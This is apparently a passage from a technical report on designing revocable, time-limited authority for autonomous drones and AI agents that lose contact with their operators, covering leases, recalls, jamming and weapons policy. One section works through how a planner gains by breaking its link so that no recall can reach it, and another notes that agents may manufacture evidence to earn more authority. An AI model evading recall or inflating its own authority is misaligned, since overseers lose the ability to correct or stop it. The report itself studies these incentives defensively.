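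Gray and Cheriton found that quite short leases give most of the benefit. In their measurements, a workstation read files 0.864 times a second. A ten-second lease therefore covers about 8.6 reads after the first, which cuts the traffic spent on checking to roughly a tenth. Total server traffic was within 5 per cent of what it would be with a lease that never expired. The measurements came from one workstation recompiling one program, so Gray and Cheriton had to estimate the effect of several users changing the same files.

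Fire drones need leases to keep operating through outages rather than to save traffic, but the benefit of longer leases probably levels off for them too. If nearly all outages on past flights over these hills lasted under three minutes, a three-minute lease would provide most of the benefit, and each additional minute would keep a recalled right in force for a full minute longer. A log of earlier outages would show whether the fire authority needed the 20-minute lease it chose.

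Different rights also need terms of different lengths. Gray and Cheriton would let the server choose a term for each file and each user, such as a zero term for a file that many people keep changing and a longer one for a distant machine. In the fire grant, the right to observe runs until 16:00 because a few unwanted pictures do little harm, while the right to drop ended at 14:38. Near the stream, the term is effectively zero because an officer must approve each drop.

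The authority's own computers can fail too. If a server at headquarters restarted at 14:30 without its lease records, headquarters would not know which aircraft held leases. The simple remedy in *Leases* is to store only the longest term ever granted and, after a restart, wait that long before making any change. If that term were 20 minutes, headquarters would have to plan for possible drops until 14:50.

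Some recent work on software agents rejects leases altogether. *Reconstructive Authority Model* (2026) proposes that a system carry no authority forward, but establish it from current conditions before each action and halt if it can't. *Operationalizing Reconstructive Authority* (2026) supports this with a theorem that, if conditions keep changing, a system that doesn't recompute its authority when it acts will eventually act on invalid authority. The proof assumes a change that invalidates the old authority, so the conclusion follows almost immediately, and the theorem sets no limit on how long that takes.

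The demand is reasonable for facts that a node can observe. Drone 2 should look at the ground again before every drop. But it can't reconstruct a decision made at headquarters without asking headquarters, so applying the demand strictly would have stopped all drops at 14:20. An office payment system with a reliable network could probably tolerate stopping whenever it lost its connection.

### Unspent loads

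Drone 3 went behind the ridge with two loads in its grant and used one. While drone 3 was silent, the coordinator might have wanted to give the other load to drone 5, which could reach the fire.

Suppose a camera aircraft photographed the southern half of sector B at 14:30 and found one fresh strip of retardant. The photograph would show that drone 3 had dropped one load, but drone 3 might still drop its second. If the coordinator passed that second load to drone 5 and drone 3 then dropped it at 14:33, the fleet could release five loads under a limit of four. If a photograph taken after 14:34, plus a margin for clock error, still showed only one strip, the coordinator could safely reassign the second load because drone 3 could no longer drop it.

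Once the authority expires, the number of loads used can no longer change, but the coordinator doesn't learn that number from the expiry. Without a photograph or a report, the coordinator would still have to treat both loads as used.

Ending a child grant before its parent leaves time to reassign whatever the child did not use. Drone 3's grant ended at 14:34 and the coordinator's at 14:38, so the coordinator had up to four minutes when it could have passed an unused load to another aircraft. If both grants had ended at 14:38, the load would have become free just as the coordinator lost the right to pass it on.

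### Recalling one delegation in a chain

No child grant may outlast its parent, so when a grant expires, every grant below it has ended too, without any message being sent. A recall, however, must reach every node that holds part of the right, and someone must first identify those nodes.

*VERA* (2026), a design for AI agents that work across several organisations, would have each recall cancel a single delegation, not everything the recipient holds. A node that still has another valid path to the same authority should keep working. Suppose the coordinator and the fire authority had each given drone 5 permission to observe. Recalling either delegation alone would leave it with the other, but recalling both should stop it observing. Software that processed the two recalls independently and then combined the lists of affected nodes would miss drone 5, because it would appear on neither list.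 *VERA* therefore requires the system to calculate the combined effect of simultaneous recalls.

It also requires anyone checking a right to use signed evidence they already hold. A drone that has lost contact with headquarters could meet this requirement and still accept a recalled right, because it would not have the signed recall. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* likewise includes revocation in its description of a delegation, but leaves the message details to later specifications.

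### Losing rights at once and regaining them slowly

Suppose the link starts to return at 14:40. Every right to drop has ended by then, and regaining contact doesn't restore any of them, so the fire authority must issue a new grant. It must also decide what happens if a condition fails and then recovers while a grant is still in force, as when smoke blocks the detector's view for a minute.

In an essay for the Modern War Institute (2026), independent researcher Burak Oktenli describes an autonomous weapon that correctly loses permission to engage when its link, navigation and sensors degrade. One reading then improves, and badly designed software restores all its permissions. An opponent who could produce that one good reading would influence when the weapon may act. Oktenli's rule is to reduce permissions immediately but restore them deliberately.

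Oktenli asks designers to state what evidence the system needs for each kind of action. If a mandatory condition fails, the system loses permission immediately. To regain it, the system needs sustained good evidence, confirmation from an independent source, new input from an operator, or some combination of these. Oktenli sets no universal waiting time, because defending against a sudden mass attack and using a weapon near civilians require different rules.

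A recovered permission should also stay tied to the evidence that justified it, so the system must check again if the sensor image, navigation solution, software version or policy changes before the action. Oktenli wants testers to attack the recovery rule, for instance with pulses of interference or a short interval without interference, and to plot which permissions the system holds throughout. The US Defense Department already requires testing under electronic attack and in degraded states but, according to Oktenli, has not yet made permissions held over time a standard measurement.

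The essay bases its argument on engineering practice and existing policy, and reports no trial. Its central asymmetry is persuasive where a wrong permission does more harm than a delay, but the essay doesn't show how long a delay should be or how often a slow recovery would cause the mission to fail.

The nearest thing to a test comes from a different rule of the same general kind. Shihab, Felde and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI*, simulated a policy that gives a software agent one of six levels of authority, from 0 to 5. The level depends on a readiness score:

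*g* = 0.5 × trust + 0.3 × stability − 0.2 × risk

If the score falls by more than 0.10 in one interval, the policy immediately cuts the level to what the new score supports. The agent rises one level only after three consecutive scores at least 0.05 above the level's upper edge. The comparison policy required three observations to either raise or lower the level.

In 100 synthetic runs with a sudden failure, the asymmetric policy restricted the agent in the same interval as the failure, while the symmetric policy did so two intervals later. The asymmetric policy also began restoring authority sooner once conditions improved, after 10.7 intervals instead of 17.1. However, more of its restorations came while the agent's trust value was still below 0.60, so restoring authority sooner was not clearly better.

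When Shihab and colleagues instead spread the same failure over 5 to 20 intervals, the asymmetric policy restricted the agent in only four of the 100 runs. Under that policy, the agent held more authority than its score supported for an average of 15.9 to 18.9 of the 20 intervals of degradation, compared with about ten under the symmetric policy.

The cause is the trigger, which lowers the agent's authority only when the score falls by more than 0.10 in one interval. Suppose the score starts at 0.70, which supports level 4, and falls by 0.09 in each of five intervals. It ends at 0.25, which supports only level 1, but the agent keeps level 4 because no single fall exceeded 0.10. Smoke often thickens gradually like this. "Contract at once" should therefore mean acting as soon as a reading crosses a fixed limit, however slowly it got there. Oktenli's wording, which refers to a failed mandatory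 condition, fits that interpretation. The simulation had no attacker and attached no actual permissions to its levels, so it gives stronger evidence that a rule is flawed than that a rule should be adopted.

A weighted score also lets good values offset a dangerous one. An agent with trust and stability of 0.95 and a risk of 0.9 scores 0.58, which is enough for level 3. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) proposes requiring every applicable condition to pass and counting an unknown as a failure. This suits the drones better, because a record of reliable flying doesn't offset the danger to a person standing under the aircraft.

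The authority a system can recover also needs a fixed upper limit. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) argues that a system may manufacture the evidence that earns it more authority, so only such a limit can bound the damage if the evidence is false. It adds that earned authority tends to rise without falling back unless something makes it decay. If a detector reports clear ground for ten minutes, drone 2 may regain the right to drop in its half of sector B, but those reports can never give it a right in sector C.

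A system should also not relax a limit in response to a violation of that limit. *Governing What You Cannot Observe* (2026) warns that an attacker could provoke violations to get looser limits. It proposes that the system instead stop, log the event and notify a person. After that, only a human adjustment or slow learning from evidence may relax the limit.

### A flickering link

Renewing the lease automatically on contact would be a serious mistake at 14:40. If headquarters' software sent drone 2 a fresh 20-minute lease as soon as it received any signal from the drone, the link could come up for two seconds, deliver the lease and fail again. Drone 2 could then drop until 15:00, and nobody could recall its right to do so.

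A stricter grant would allow drops only while the drone was in contact, so that an order to halt could reach it. But if the link were intermittent, the drone would repeatedly lose and regain the right to drop. This table compares a grant that restores the right as soon as contact returns with one that first requires 60 seconds of unbroken contact. Both withdraw the right as soon as contact fails.

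| Contact begins | Lasts | With no waiting period | With a 60-second waiting period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:40:00 | 20 seconds | Right returns, then ends at 14:40:20 | No right |
| 14:40:50 | 15 seconds | Right returns, then ends at 14:41:05 | No right |
| 14:41:40 | 50 seconds | Right returns, then ends at 14:42:30 | No right |
| 14:42:40 | Steady from then on | Right returns | Right returns at 14:43:40 |

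Without the waiting period, the right changes seven times in less than three minutes. If a drop needs a 40-second approach, the drone abandons two approaches and completes the third ten seconds before losing contact again. With the waiting period, the right changes only once, but the drone loses 145 seconds in which the other grant would have let it drop. That could matter a good deal in a fast-moving fire.

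The waiting period is a form of *hysteresis*, which makes a system harder to switch back than to switch in the first place. For example, a thermostat that turns the heating on at 18 degrees and off at 20 avoids constant switching around one temperature. For the smoke detector, the grant could withdraw the right when confidence that the ground is clear falls below 95 per cent, and restore it only after confidence has stayed above 98 per cent for a minute.

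Goujon connects hysteresis with a 1999 result in control theory by Hespanha and Morse. A system that switches among several modes can become unstable even if each mode is stable by itself. It stays stable if all the modes share a common margin of stability and the system remains in each one long enough on average. A system that doesn't meet these conditions may still be stable. The theorem can't establish whether a drone should have a given permission, since a drone that never switches could still have the wrong one.

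The 60-second wait applies only while the drone lacks a right. This prevents rapid switching, because the drone must spend a full minute without the right before regaining it. If the drone had to stay in every mode for a minimum time, it would have to keep a right after the conditions for it had failed, which would conflict with immediate withdrawal.

An opponent could exploit the waiting period with a one-second burst of interference every minute. Each stretch of contact would last only 59 seconds, so the right would never return, even though the link was working more than 98 per cent of the time. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) uses the term "authority-denial attack" for an attempt to make a system repeatedly give up its authority. It recommends distinguishing well-supported evidence of a critical failure from ambiguous signs, and limiting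 the response to the rights affected. It also says that hysteresis must not delay a protective response once the system has confirmed such a failure.

For the drones, a better rule might require contact in 55 of the last 60 seconds. They would still lose the right whenever contact failed, but a one-second burst of interference would suspend it for about one second. For the link in the table, the right would return at 14:43:35, five seconds earlier than under the previous rule. Oktenli's testers would presumably then look for a pattern of interference that defeats the new rule.

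### Old orders and two coordinators

A returning link can deliver old messages. Suppose a relay station stored the renewal that headquarters sent at 14:23 and forwards it to drone 2 at 14:41, with a genuine signature. If drone 2 counts 20 minutes from arrival, it may drop until 15:01. If the message carries its own end time of 14:43, it gives the drone only two more minutes, but headquarters had already recalled the right to drop over the northern half at 14:26.

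The enforcement point can refuse this message if renewals extend only grants that are still running. If every order is numbered, as the versions of a grant are, a drone can also reject older orders that arrive late. It would then ignore the halt of 14:26 if that order arrived after a new grant, which is safe only if each new grant restates the complete set of rights. The drone can also send headquarters a random number when contact returns. If the signed reply includes that number, headquarters must have written the reply after contact returned.

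Old plans saved on board need similar treatment. A drone that restarts at 14:42 might find a saved instruction to release its second load. *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes the state a system has saved from the state it is allowed to resume. Under this approach, refusing to resume can be correct even if the task stays unfinished. The drone can keep its maps and load count, but it must submit the drop to its enforcement point as a new proposal.

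Replacing the coordinator raises a more awkward problem. Headquarters should wait for the old coordinator's lease to end before appointing drone 5, but this is not always enough. As Kleppmann (2016) shows in *How to do distributed locking*, a program can pause for longer than its lease, then resume with its next instruction without detecting that the lease has expired. The old coordinator might check its lease at 14:37, freeze, and send drone 4 an order at 14:41, when drone 5 was already in charge. Third Bit's *Distributed Lock Manager* uses the term "split-brain scenario" for the result, in which two processes use the same resource at once.

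The standard remedy is a *fencing token*, a number that increases each time somebody new takes control. In an example from the software company Hazelcast, one client receives token 1, pauses and loses its lock. A second client takes over and sends its higher token to the service they share. When the first client returns, the service rejects its request. If the old coordinator has token 7 and drone 5 has taken over with token 8, drone 4 can refuse the old coordinator's order without knowing why it came late. According to a note in the code of etcd, a program that stores shared data for groups of servers, leases depend on clocks at both ends, so the resource has to check the token.

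The protection is weaker in a fleet, because there is no single resource that both coordinators must use. Drone 4 rejects token 7 only if it has already received token 8. A drone still behind the ridge has not received token 8 and would accept orders from the old coordinator until its own grant expired. Two drones with different coordinators could also treat the same strip, because nothing on the hillside checks tokens. The end times and the separate load counts limit the harm in these cases.

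### Reconciling the records

When contact returns, headquarters still has four loads marked as allotted. Drones 2 and 3 each report one drop, which leaves two loads for a new grant. Before issuing it, headquarters should compare the reports with tank levels and pictures of the ground. The logs may also have gaps. *Guardrailed Meta-Agent Loops* (2026) notes that a ledger of computing work can limit only work the system durably recorded. If the sources disagree, headquarters should assume the higher number of drops until someone has inspected the aircraft.

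Records with the same total can also list different actions. *Guardrailed Meta-Agent Loops* reports 240 recovery tests in which an automated research system crashed at chosen points. All 240 ended with the right scientific outcome, but the execution record also matched in only 210, since a recovered system may repeat calls. Repeating a calculation usually only wastes time, but repeating a drop puts a second load on the ground, so headquarters should compare the individual entries as well as the final count.

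It also has to put the entries in order. In Gilbert and Lynch's scheme, a central node numbers late changes in the order it learns of them, which is enough for every node to agree on the latest value. Investigators, however, need to know the order in which events happened. If drone 3 regained contact before drone 2, a list ordered by arrival would put drone 3's drop first, even if drone 2 had dropped first. Each entry should therefore record both when the event happened and when the entry reached headquarters.

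Even a list in the correct order could mislead, because it would show a halt at 14:26 and a drop by drone 2 at 14:27, as if the drone had received the halt and dropped anyway. Drone 2's entry must therefore include the number of the last order it had received. An investigator can then see that the halt had not reached it, and examine what the fire authority did about the crew in the meantime.

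## Why losing contact should not add rights

Drone 2's drop at 14:27 landed in the wrong place, but the fire authority had granted the right to make it. Suppose the grant had also said, "After 30 minutes of silence, you may also drop retardant in sector C." If the link had stayed down, this permission would have taken effect at 14:50. The right to drop in sector B, where the fire authority had wanted retardant, would have expired 12 minutes earlier. The fleet would then have been allowed to drop retardant on a track in sector C that families might be using to leave the village.

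The *disconnection rule* is the principle that a node must not gain rights when it loses its link. The rule can be read in two ways, so people who accept it can still disagree about what it requires.

### Two forms of the rule

Under the *weak form*, every right that a disconnected node uses must come from a grant issued by the authority plane. Under the *strong form*, a disconnected node has, at any moment, only rights that it would already have if connected. This report uses the distinction for clarity, but it is not established in doctrine or engineering.

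In set notation, let *R*(*m*, *s*, *τ*) be the rights that a node holds when it has received the messages *m*, its clock and sensors show *s*, and it has received nothing for *τ* minutes. A value of *τ* = 0 means that it is in contact. Let *G*(*m*) be all the rights that the grants among those messages confer under any condition. Then, for every *τ* above zero:

Weak form: *R*(*m*, *s*, *τ*) ⊆ *G*(*m*)

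Strong form: *R*(*m*, *s*, *τ*) ⊆ *R*(*m*, *s*, 0)

A connected node also gets its rights only from grants, so *R*(*m*, *s*, 0) lies inside *G*(*m*), and any node that satisfies the strong form also satisfies the weak one. The sentence about sector C shows that a node can satisfy the weak form without satisfying the strong one. The fire authority wrote and signed that sentence, so the right to drop in sector C is in *G*(*m*). After 31 minutes of silence, the right is also in *R*(*m*, *s*, 31). But it isn't in *R*(*m*, *s*, 0), because a coordinator in contact with headquarters at that same moment would not be allowed to drop there.

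| Wording in the grant | Weak form | Strong form |
|---|---|---|
| Observe until 16:00, in or out of contact | Meets | Meets |
| Stop all drops after ten minutes of silence | Meets | Meets |
| Fly home by the filed route whenever no permitted task is left | Meets | Meets |
| If the fire crosses the ridge, treat the marked strip in sector C | Meets | Meets |
| After 30 minutes of silence, you may also drop in sector C | Meets | Breaks |
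| No wording; the coordinator decides by itself that sector C needs a drop | Breaks | Breaks |

The strong form uses the same *m* on both sides so that it compares two nodes with the same orders, one in contact and one not. If drone 2 had been in contact at 14:27, it would have received the halt and lost its right to drop. Using that better-informed drone as the comparison would rule out the drop, along with every other action a cut-off node could take, since headquarters might have recalled any of them. The strong form therefore lets a lease continue while a node is out of contact and relies on the lease's end to limit the damage from a missed recall.

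A drafter can satisfy the strong form and still leave much of the danger in place. The order "From 14:50 you may also drop in sector C, unless told otherwise" gives connected and silent nodes the same right, so losing contact adds no rights. But if the link failed at 14:49, headquarters still couldn't withdraw the right. The strong form does make the fire authority accept the right in ordinary conditions, with its own staff watching the drops. An officer who wouldn't sign an order on those terms should hesitate to sign one that grants the right only when contact is lost.

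### What a long silence means

A ridge or a jammer can cause the same silence as a fire at headquarters that leaves nobody to ask. Someone who writes a 30-minute clause probably has a disaster like the fire in mind, but headquarters may be working normally and may have just recalled the order, as it did at 14:26. The clause does the most damage after a recall, because it widens the fleet's rights while the fire authority is trying to narrow them.

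A defender of the clause can reply that harmless explanations become less likely as the silence goes on. That is true, and a rough calculation shows by how much. Suppose ordinary faults begin 100 times as often as disasters that silence headquarters for good. Suppose also that an ordinary fault lasts ten minutes on average and is equally likely to end in any minute. The number of ordinary faults still going after 30 minutes, for each disaster, is

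100 × e^(−30/10) ≈ 5

After 30 minutes without contact, the chance that headquarters is gone is about one in six. After an hour, only one ordinary fault remains for every four disasters, and the chance rises to four in five. On these figures, the drafter's only mistake was to choose 30 minutes instead of an hour.

Jamming undermines this solution. A longer wait rules out faults that end by themselves, but a jammer who knows how long the node will wait can keep transmitting for longer. If determined jamming is as common as disasters at headquarters, the chance after an hour of silence that the cause is a disaster falls from 80 to 44 per cent, and it never passes 50 per cent however long the node waits. These frequencies are invented, but whatever the real ones are, the chance cannot exceed the share of disasters among all the causes that can last indefinitely.

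### What a jammer could gain

Forging a grant requires the fire authority's private key, but the clause about silence lets someone change the fleet's permissions without it. A landowner with a barn in sector C could get retardant allowed there by jamming the fleet's radio link for half an hour with a strong enough transmitter.

Under the strong form, the landowner can't create a right by jamming the link, but he can stop the fire authority from withdrawing one. If he had caused the outage at 14:20, he would have blocked the halt at 14:26, and drone 2 would have kept its right to drop until 14:38. Jamming can still do harm, but the landowner can exploit only rights that the fire authority had already granted, and for no longer than it had agreed to. This limit seems to be the most convincing argument for the strong form, because it doesn't depend on how often links fail or how good the node's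 judgement is.

The case against adding rights when contact is lost is weaker where nobody has a motive to interfere. Voyager's operators need not worry much about jamming beyond the planets, so they might accept a clause that gives the spacecraft more authority if it loses contact, though the same clause would be reckless for an aircraft over a village.

### Less knowledge, and nobody to approve

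A node that is cut off also knows less, because it has only its own observations and no reports from headquarters. If its observations of the fire are good enough to justify a drop in sector C when it is cut off, they are at least as good when headquarters is also sending reports. Any right that rests on the node's local knowledge should therefore belong to the connected node too.

The drafter of the clause has a good answer: the right doesn't depend on local knowledge. While the link works, the fire authority can decide about sector C itself, so it has no reason to give the decision away. Once the link fails, either a badly informed coordinator decides or nobody does. The coordinator's lack of information isn't enough on its own to rule out letting it decide, but the drafter has to show that acting on old information would on average be better than waiting. That would be hard to show for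 dropping retardant on a possible evacuation route.

The argument from approval is decisive against a coordinator that gives itself a right. If the coordinator had decided at 14:30 to treat sector C, investigators would have found a drop in the log that no grant covered and no person had approved. The argument is weaker against the 30-minute clause, because an officer signed the clause. The officer could not foresee the exact situation, but this is true of every pre-authorised action.

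The remaining doubt is whether the condition for the right was ever met. A photograph can establish whether the fire had crossed the ridge by 14:50, but not that drone 2 received nothing. Headquarters can prove that it was transmitting, but the only record that nothing arrived is on the drone, and a jammed channel, a broken receiver and a flight path behind a hill all leave the same empty log. Investigators could show that an officer approved the clause, but they would have to rely on the node's own record to show that it applied. An independent monitor on the receiver would help if the receiver was broken, but not if the drone flew behind a hill, because the planner chooses the flight path.

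### The incentive to lose the link

A drone's planner can break contact by choosing a route behind a hill. It picks the plan with the highest score, and a plan that breaks contact may score higher because the drone can't be recalled while out of contact. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) examines this problem in artificial intelligence (AI), with an off switch as the form of recall. The paper calls a system corrigible if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it or shut it down. It points out that a system pursuing almost any goal has a default reason not to cooperate, because the system can't achieve the goal after it is shut down.

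Suppose finishing the job is worth 10 to the node, a recall is worth 2, and the probability of a recall is 0.3. Suppose also that the node can finish the job with or without a link.

Staying connected: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6

Cutting the link: 10

The node gains 2.4 by cutting the link, even though both forms of the rule hold and it acquires no new right. The gain comes only from preventing a recall from arriving. If silence also added a right worth another 4 to the node, cutting the link would be worth 14 and the gain would rise to 6.4. The strong form of the rule removes the extra 4 but leaves the original incentive of 2.4.

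Rights that lapse in silence can remove the rest. If a node that cuts the link loses the right to finish, and what it can still do is worth 5, then it does better to stay connected for 7.6. In general, let *F* be the value of finishing, *C* the value of a recall, *p* the probability of a recall and *L* the value of what a cut-off node can still achieve. Cutting the link pays only if

*L* > *F* − *p*(*F* − *C*)

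With *L* at 5, cutting the link is again the better option for a node once the probability of a recall exceeds 0.625. The lapse therefore deters a node least when a recall is most likely, which may also be when the authority most needs the recall to arrive.

Whether the lapse deters a node from cutting its link also depends on when it happens. If the node has a chance *q* of finishing before its rights lapse, cutting the link is worth 10*q* + 5(1 − *q*), which exceeds 7.6 once *q* passes 0.52. At 14:27 drone 2 had 11 minutes left on its grant and needed about one minute for a drop, so a lease that long would not deter it. A lapse that began with the first minute of silence would deter it, but would also have grounded the fleet at 14:21. The lease that best keeps work going through an outage is therefore close to the worst one for deterring a node from cutting its link.

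The other way to change the result is to change the score. The designer could raise the value of a recall from 2 to 10, which makes staying connected worth exactly 10, the same as cutting the link. Soares and colleagues analyse this kind of adjustment and find that it falls short of what they want. A system that scores the same whether or not the switch works has no incentive to keep it working, so the planner would still fly behind the hill if that route were slightly shorter. Setting the value too high is worse. If a recall is worth 12, staying connected is worth 10.6, and the planner could score even higher by provoking a recall.

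*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) models a robot that is unsure how good its action would be for a human. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or let the human decide whether to switch it off. If the human presses the switch only when the action would be harmful, the robot does at least as well by leaving the decision to the human as by choosing either of the other options, because it learns something from the human's choice.

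The calculation above left this out by assuming that finishing was worth 10 even when headquarters wanted to stop the job. Suppose instead that finishing against a recall is worth −20, because headquarters recalls a drop when someone is walking underneath. Cutting the link is then worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−20) = 1, while staying connected is still worth 7.6. Even if some recalls are mistakes, and finishing would have been worth 10 in those cases, the node should stay connected unless more than about 73 per cent of recalls are mistakes.

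As Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recognise, a robot benefits from asking only if it is uncertain of its own assessment. A real drone may also be scored on a simple measure, such as loads delivered per flight, that doesn't account for why people issue recalls. If flights behind the ridge finish more often because no halt can reach them, software that learns from past flights could start choosing routes there more often, even though nobody intended it. The fire authority should therefore require a reason for any time spent in a mapped radio shadow, and refuse routes through it when the task doesn't require them.

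### Directive 3000.09 and the lost link

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), usually known as Directive 3000.09, included a rule on lost communications for semi-autonomous weapons that were part of unmanned platforms. Semi-autonomous weapons engage only targets that an operator has selected. The directive required designers to ensure that "in the event of degraded or lost communications" these weapons would not select and engage any target that an authorised operator had not already selected.

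This clause applies the strong form to a single right, the right to choose targets. A connected semi-autonomous weapon didn't have that right, and the clause kept it from gaining the right when its link failed. The weapon could still engage a target that an operator had picked before the link failed, and the clause didn't limit how long before.

The clause also fell short of a complete ban. A later paragraph allowed weapons outside the standard policies to go ahead if two under secretaries and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff approved them, once before formal development and again before fielding. On a plain reading, the department could have used this process to approve a weapon that broke the lost-communications clause.

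The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) replaced the earlier directive and doesn't contain the clause in its policy, review guidelines or glossary, but other provisions keep some of its effect. A semi-autonomous weapon is exempt from senior review only if its makers don't intend it to work autonomously in any mode. A weapon designed to choose its own targets after losing its link has an autonomous mode, so senior officials would have to approve it.

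If a weapon started choosing targets after losing its link, without anyone having intended it to, that would count as a failure. The 2023 glossary lists jamming and degraded communications among the causes of failure, and the directive requires designers to minimise the probability and consequences of failures. But the glossary defines this as reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still meeting the mission's objectives. It expressly states that this does not mean achieving the lowest possible risk by never engaging.

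The 2023 text is stricter in one respect. If a weapon can't complete an engagement within the limits its commander intended, the 2012 text required it to stop or "seek" more input from an operator before continuing, while the 2023 text requires it to stop or "obtain" that input. A weapon with a dead link can send a request for input but can't obtain any, so under the 2023 wording it has to stop.

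The change still matters to anyone who builds or tests such a weapon, because the 2012 clause described a property that an engineer could check by unplugging the radio. Under the 2023 text, how a weapon should handle a lost link depends more on what its makers intended and what officials find acceptable.

Even the 2012 clause would have left many weapons unchanged. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the office that rewrote the directive, described one of them to Schneider in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*. A pilot launches a missile at what the pilot believes is an enemy radar. After a certain distance, the missile switches on its seeker, finds a radar and destroys it, with no human supervision after launch. The radar might be on top of a school. This missile meets both forms of the disconnection rule, because it has no link to lose and its rights are the same from launch to impact.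 The rule limits the rights a weapon can gain by losing contact, but it can't make a careless grant of rights safe.

### The 2026 doctrine and the unfinished revision

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new version of its joint targeting doctrine, the official procedures by which US forces decide what to fire at. It didn't publish the document, but Bloomberg reviewed it, and NDTV carried the report. A new chapter on the future describes a move from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and says the speed of war and adversaries' progress may require completely autonomous systems. The document also warns against relying too much on AI output without human oversight. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets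 autonomously.

The move from initiating to monitoring would reverse what happens by default when a link fails. If a human has to start each action, no new action starts after the link breaks. If the AI starts actions while a human monitors, the actions continue unless the designers have arranged otherwise. The second system can still comply with both forms of the disconnection rule, because its rights can be the same with and without the link. The rule doesn't require that a human remain able to intervene. That would take a separate requirement, for instance that the right to initiate lapses when the monitor can no longer reach the system. The chapter describes a possible future, and is neither a decision to build such systems nor an authorisation of any particular weapon.

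The rule on autonomy, Directive 3000.09, was also due for revision. Weaver (2026), in *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*, reported on 8 June that the president was directing the military and national security agencies to adopt AI faster. The memorandum behind this, dated 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026), which cites sources from as late as November, found no public evidence of whether the Pentagon had done so.

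We can infer little about what happened from the lack of evidence, because the department had revised its targeting doctrine that spring without announcing it. On 30 September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth presented a new Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. So the department was expanding its autonomous forces while outsiders could not tell which version of the rule applied to those forces.

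Outside the government, much of the argument is about definitions. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, favours updating the existing ones. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem*, Horowitz and Lauren Kahn argue that lawmakers should ask how autonomous a weapon is instead of whether it is autonomous. Lost links are a further reason to ask this. A weapon might need an operator to choose its target while in contact but choose for itself after losing contact, so no single label would describe it. A revised directive could require separate lists of each weapon's rights in and out of contact. Reviewers would then look for any right on the out-of-contact list that is missing from the other.

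### AULA: authority that ends at limits set in advance

Blycha and colleagues propose the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), in which the legal document that grants authority also provides for its lapse. An organisation registers each AI agent, which for them includes drones and robots, and ties it to a legally responsible person. It then writes the agent's authority into a "smart legal instrument", a legal text that pairs its clauses with code. A component called the legal interlock tests each act against the instrument before the act happens, and can allow it, deny it, forward it, or escalate it to a person.

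When contact is lost, the interlock works from the last copy of the instruments it received. That copy is valid only within limits that people wrote into it, such as an area, a period or a class of target. When the agent reaches a limit, its authority narrows, pauses or ends without a further message. If someone recalls the authority while the link is down, the recall stops the device when the link comes back.

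Blycha and colleagues illustrate this with a fictional search and rescue drone in the mountains. Its mission plan has four clauses that run on dedicated hardware inside the aircraft and two that run at headquarters. The hardware tests every manoeuvre against its four clauses, whether or not the drone has a link to headquarters. When contact returns, the drone sends headquarters a record of its decisions, and headquarters checks it against the other two clauses. This check can detect a breach only after it has happened, so a planner has to put any clause that governs an irreversible action on the aircraft.

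Blycha and colleagues also expect a software component to learn how the responsible person handles escalated cases and imitate those decisions. The component may deny an act, narrow the agent's authority or request another approval, but it may not widen that authority beyond the instruments. If the person always approves a certain kind of act, the component can propose a change to the instrument, which takes effect only if the person approves it. A faulty or dishonest component can therefore fail to stop something that the instruments allow, but it can't permit something that they forbid. This is the right result for a node out of contact, because nobody is there to approve a wider instrument.

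The instruments also limit how far the learning component may narrow an agent's authority, because an agent that wrongly gives up authority may leave its owner in breach of a contract. The disconnection rule sets no such limit. A node that gave up every right at the first sign of radio interference would be useless, yet it would still comply with both forms of the rule.

AULA would make the weak form hard to break, but it doesn't guarantee the strong one. Its limit on widening applies to the learning component, not to the people who draft the instruments. As described, an officer could write "after 30 minutes of silence, the aircraft may also search the next valley," and the interlock would enforce it. In all of AULA's own examples, authority ends when contact is lost, so the strong form fits the intent of the design, but it would need to be an explicit rule for drafters.

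The evidence for AULA is thin. Blycha and colleagues plan simulations to measure how much it reduces unlawful acts, and list empirical validation among their open questions. They cite a provisional patent application for the enforcement hardware. They claim that the safeguards' effects multiply, so that each added layer lowers the chance of an unlawful act, but acknowledge that this holds only if the layers fail independently. Link loss can disable several layers at once. It cuts the drone off from the human who would answer an escalation, the clauses that run at headquarters, and any recalls, leaving it with its four local clauses.

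### Would the rule give jammers a sanctuary?

If aircraft lose rights when they lose contact, an attacker with a jammer can create an area where the fleet is not allowed to act. An enemy who wants to move a convoy, or an arsonist who wants a hillside to burn, only has to bring a transmitter. This objection is serious because the attacker doesn't need to defeat the aircraft. The fleet's own enforcement points would stop them from acting, and better-engineered enforcement points would stop them more reliably.

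Part of the reply is that the disconnection rule forbids rights from growing but doesn't require them to shrink. A node that keeps every right it had in contact obeys the strong form of the rule as fully as one that stops acting. Rights shrink because leases end, and the authority chooses how long the leases last. In the fire, an outage began at 14:20, but drops in sector B were still allowed until 14:38.

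The size of the sanctuary depends on the length of the lease. Suppose an aircraft flies at 40 metres a second and receives a fresh 20-minute lease just before it enters the jammed area. It can travel 48 kilometres before the lease expires, so a jammer with a range of ten kilometres would protect no ground from an aircraft that already had its task. With a two-minute lease, the aircraft can travel only 4.8 kilometres, so it can't reach the middle of the same area. Shrinking the sanctuary is another reason to choose a longer lease, but it has to be weighed against the fact that a recalled right would stay in force for longer.

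A lease issued before the link fails helps only with actions that somebody could approve in advance. It does not cover a target that appears after the failure. A convoy that enters the jammed area after that would therefore be safer from this fleet than from one that widened its own rights when it lost contact.

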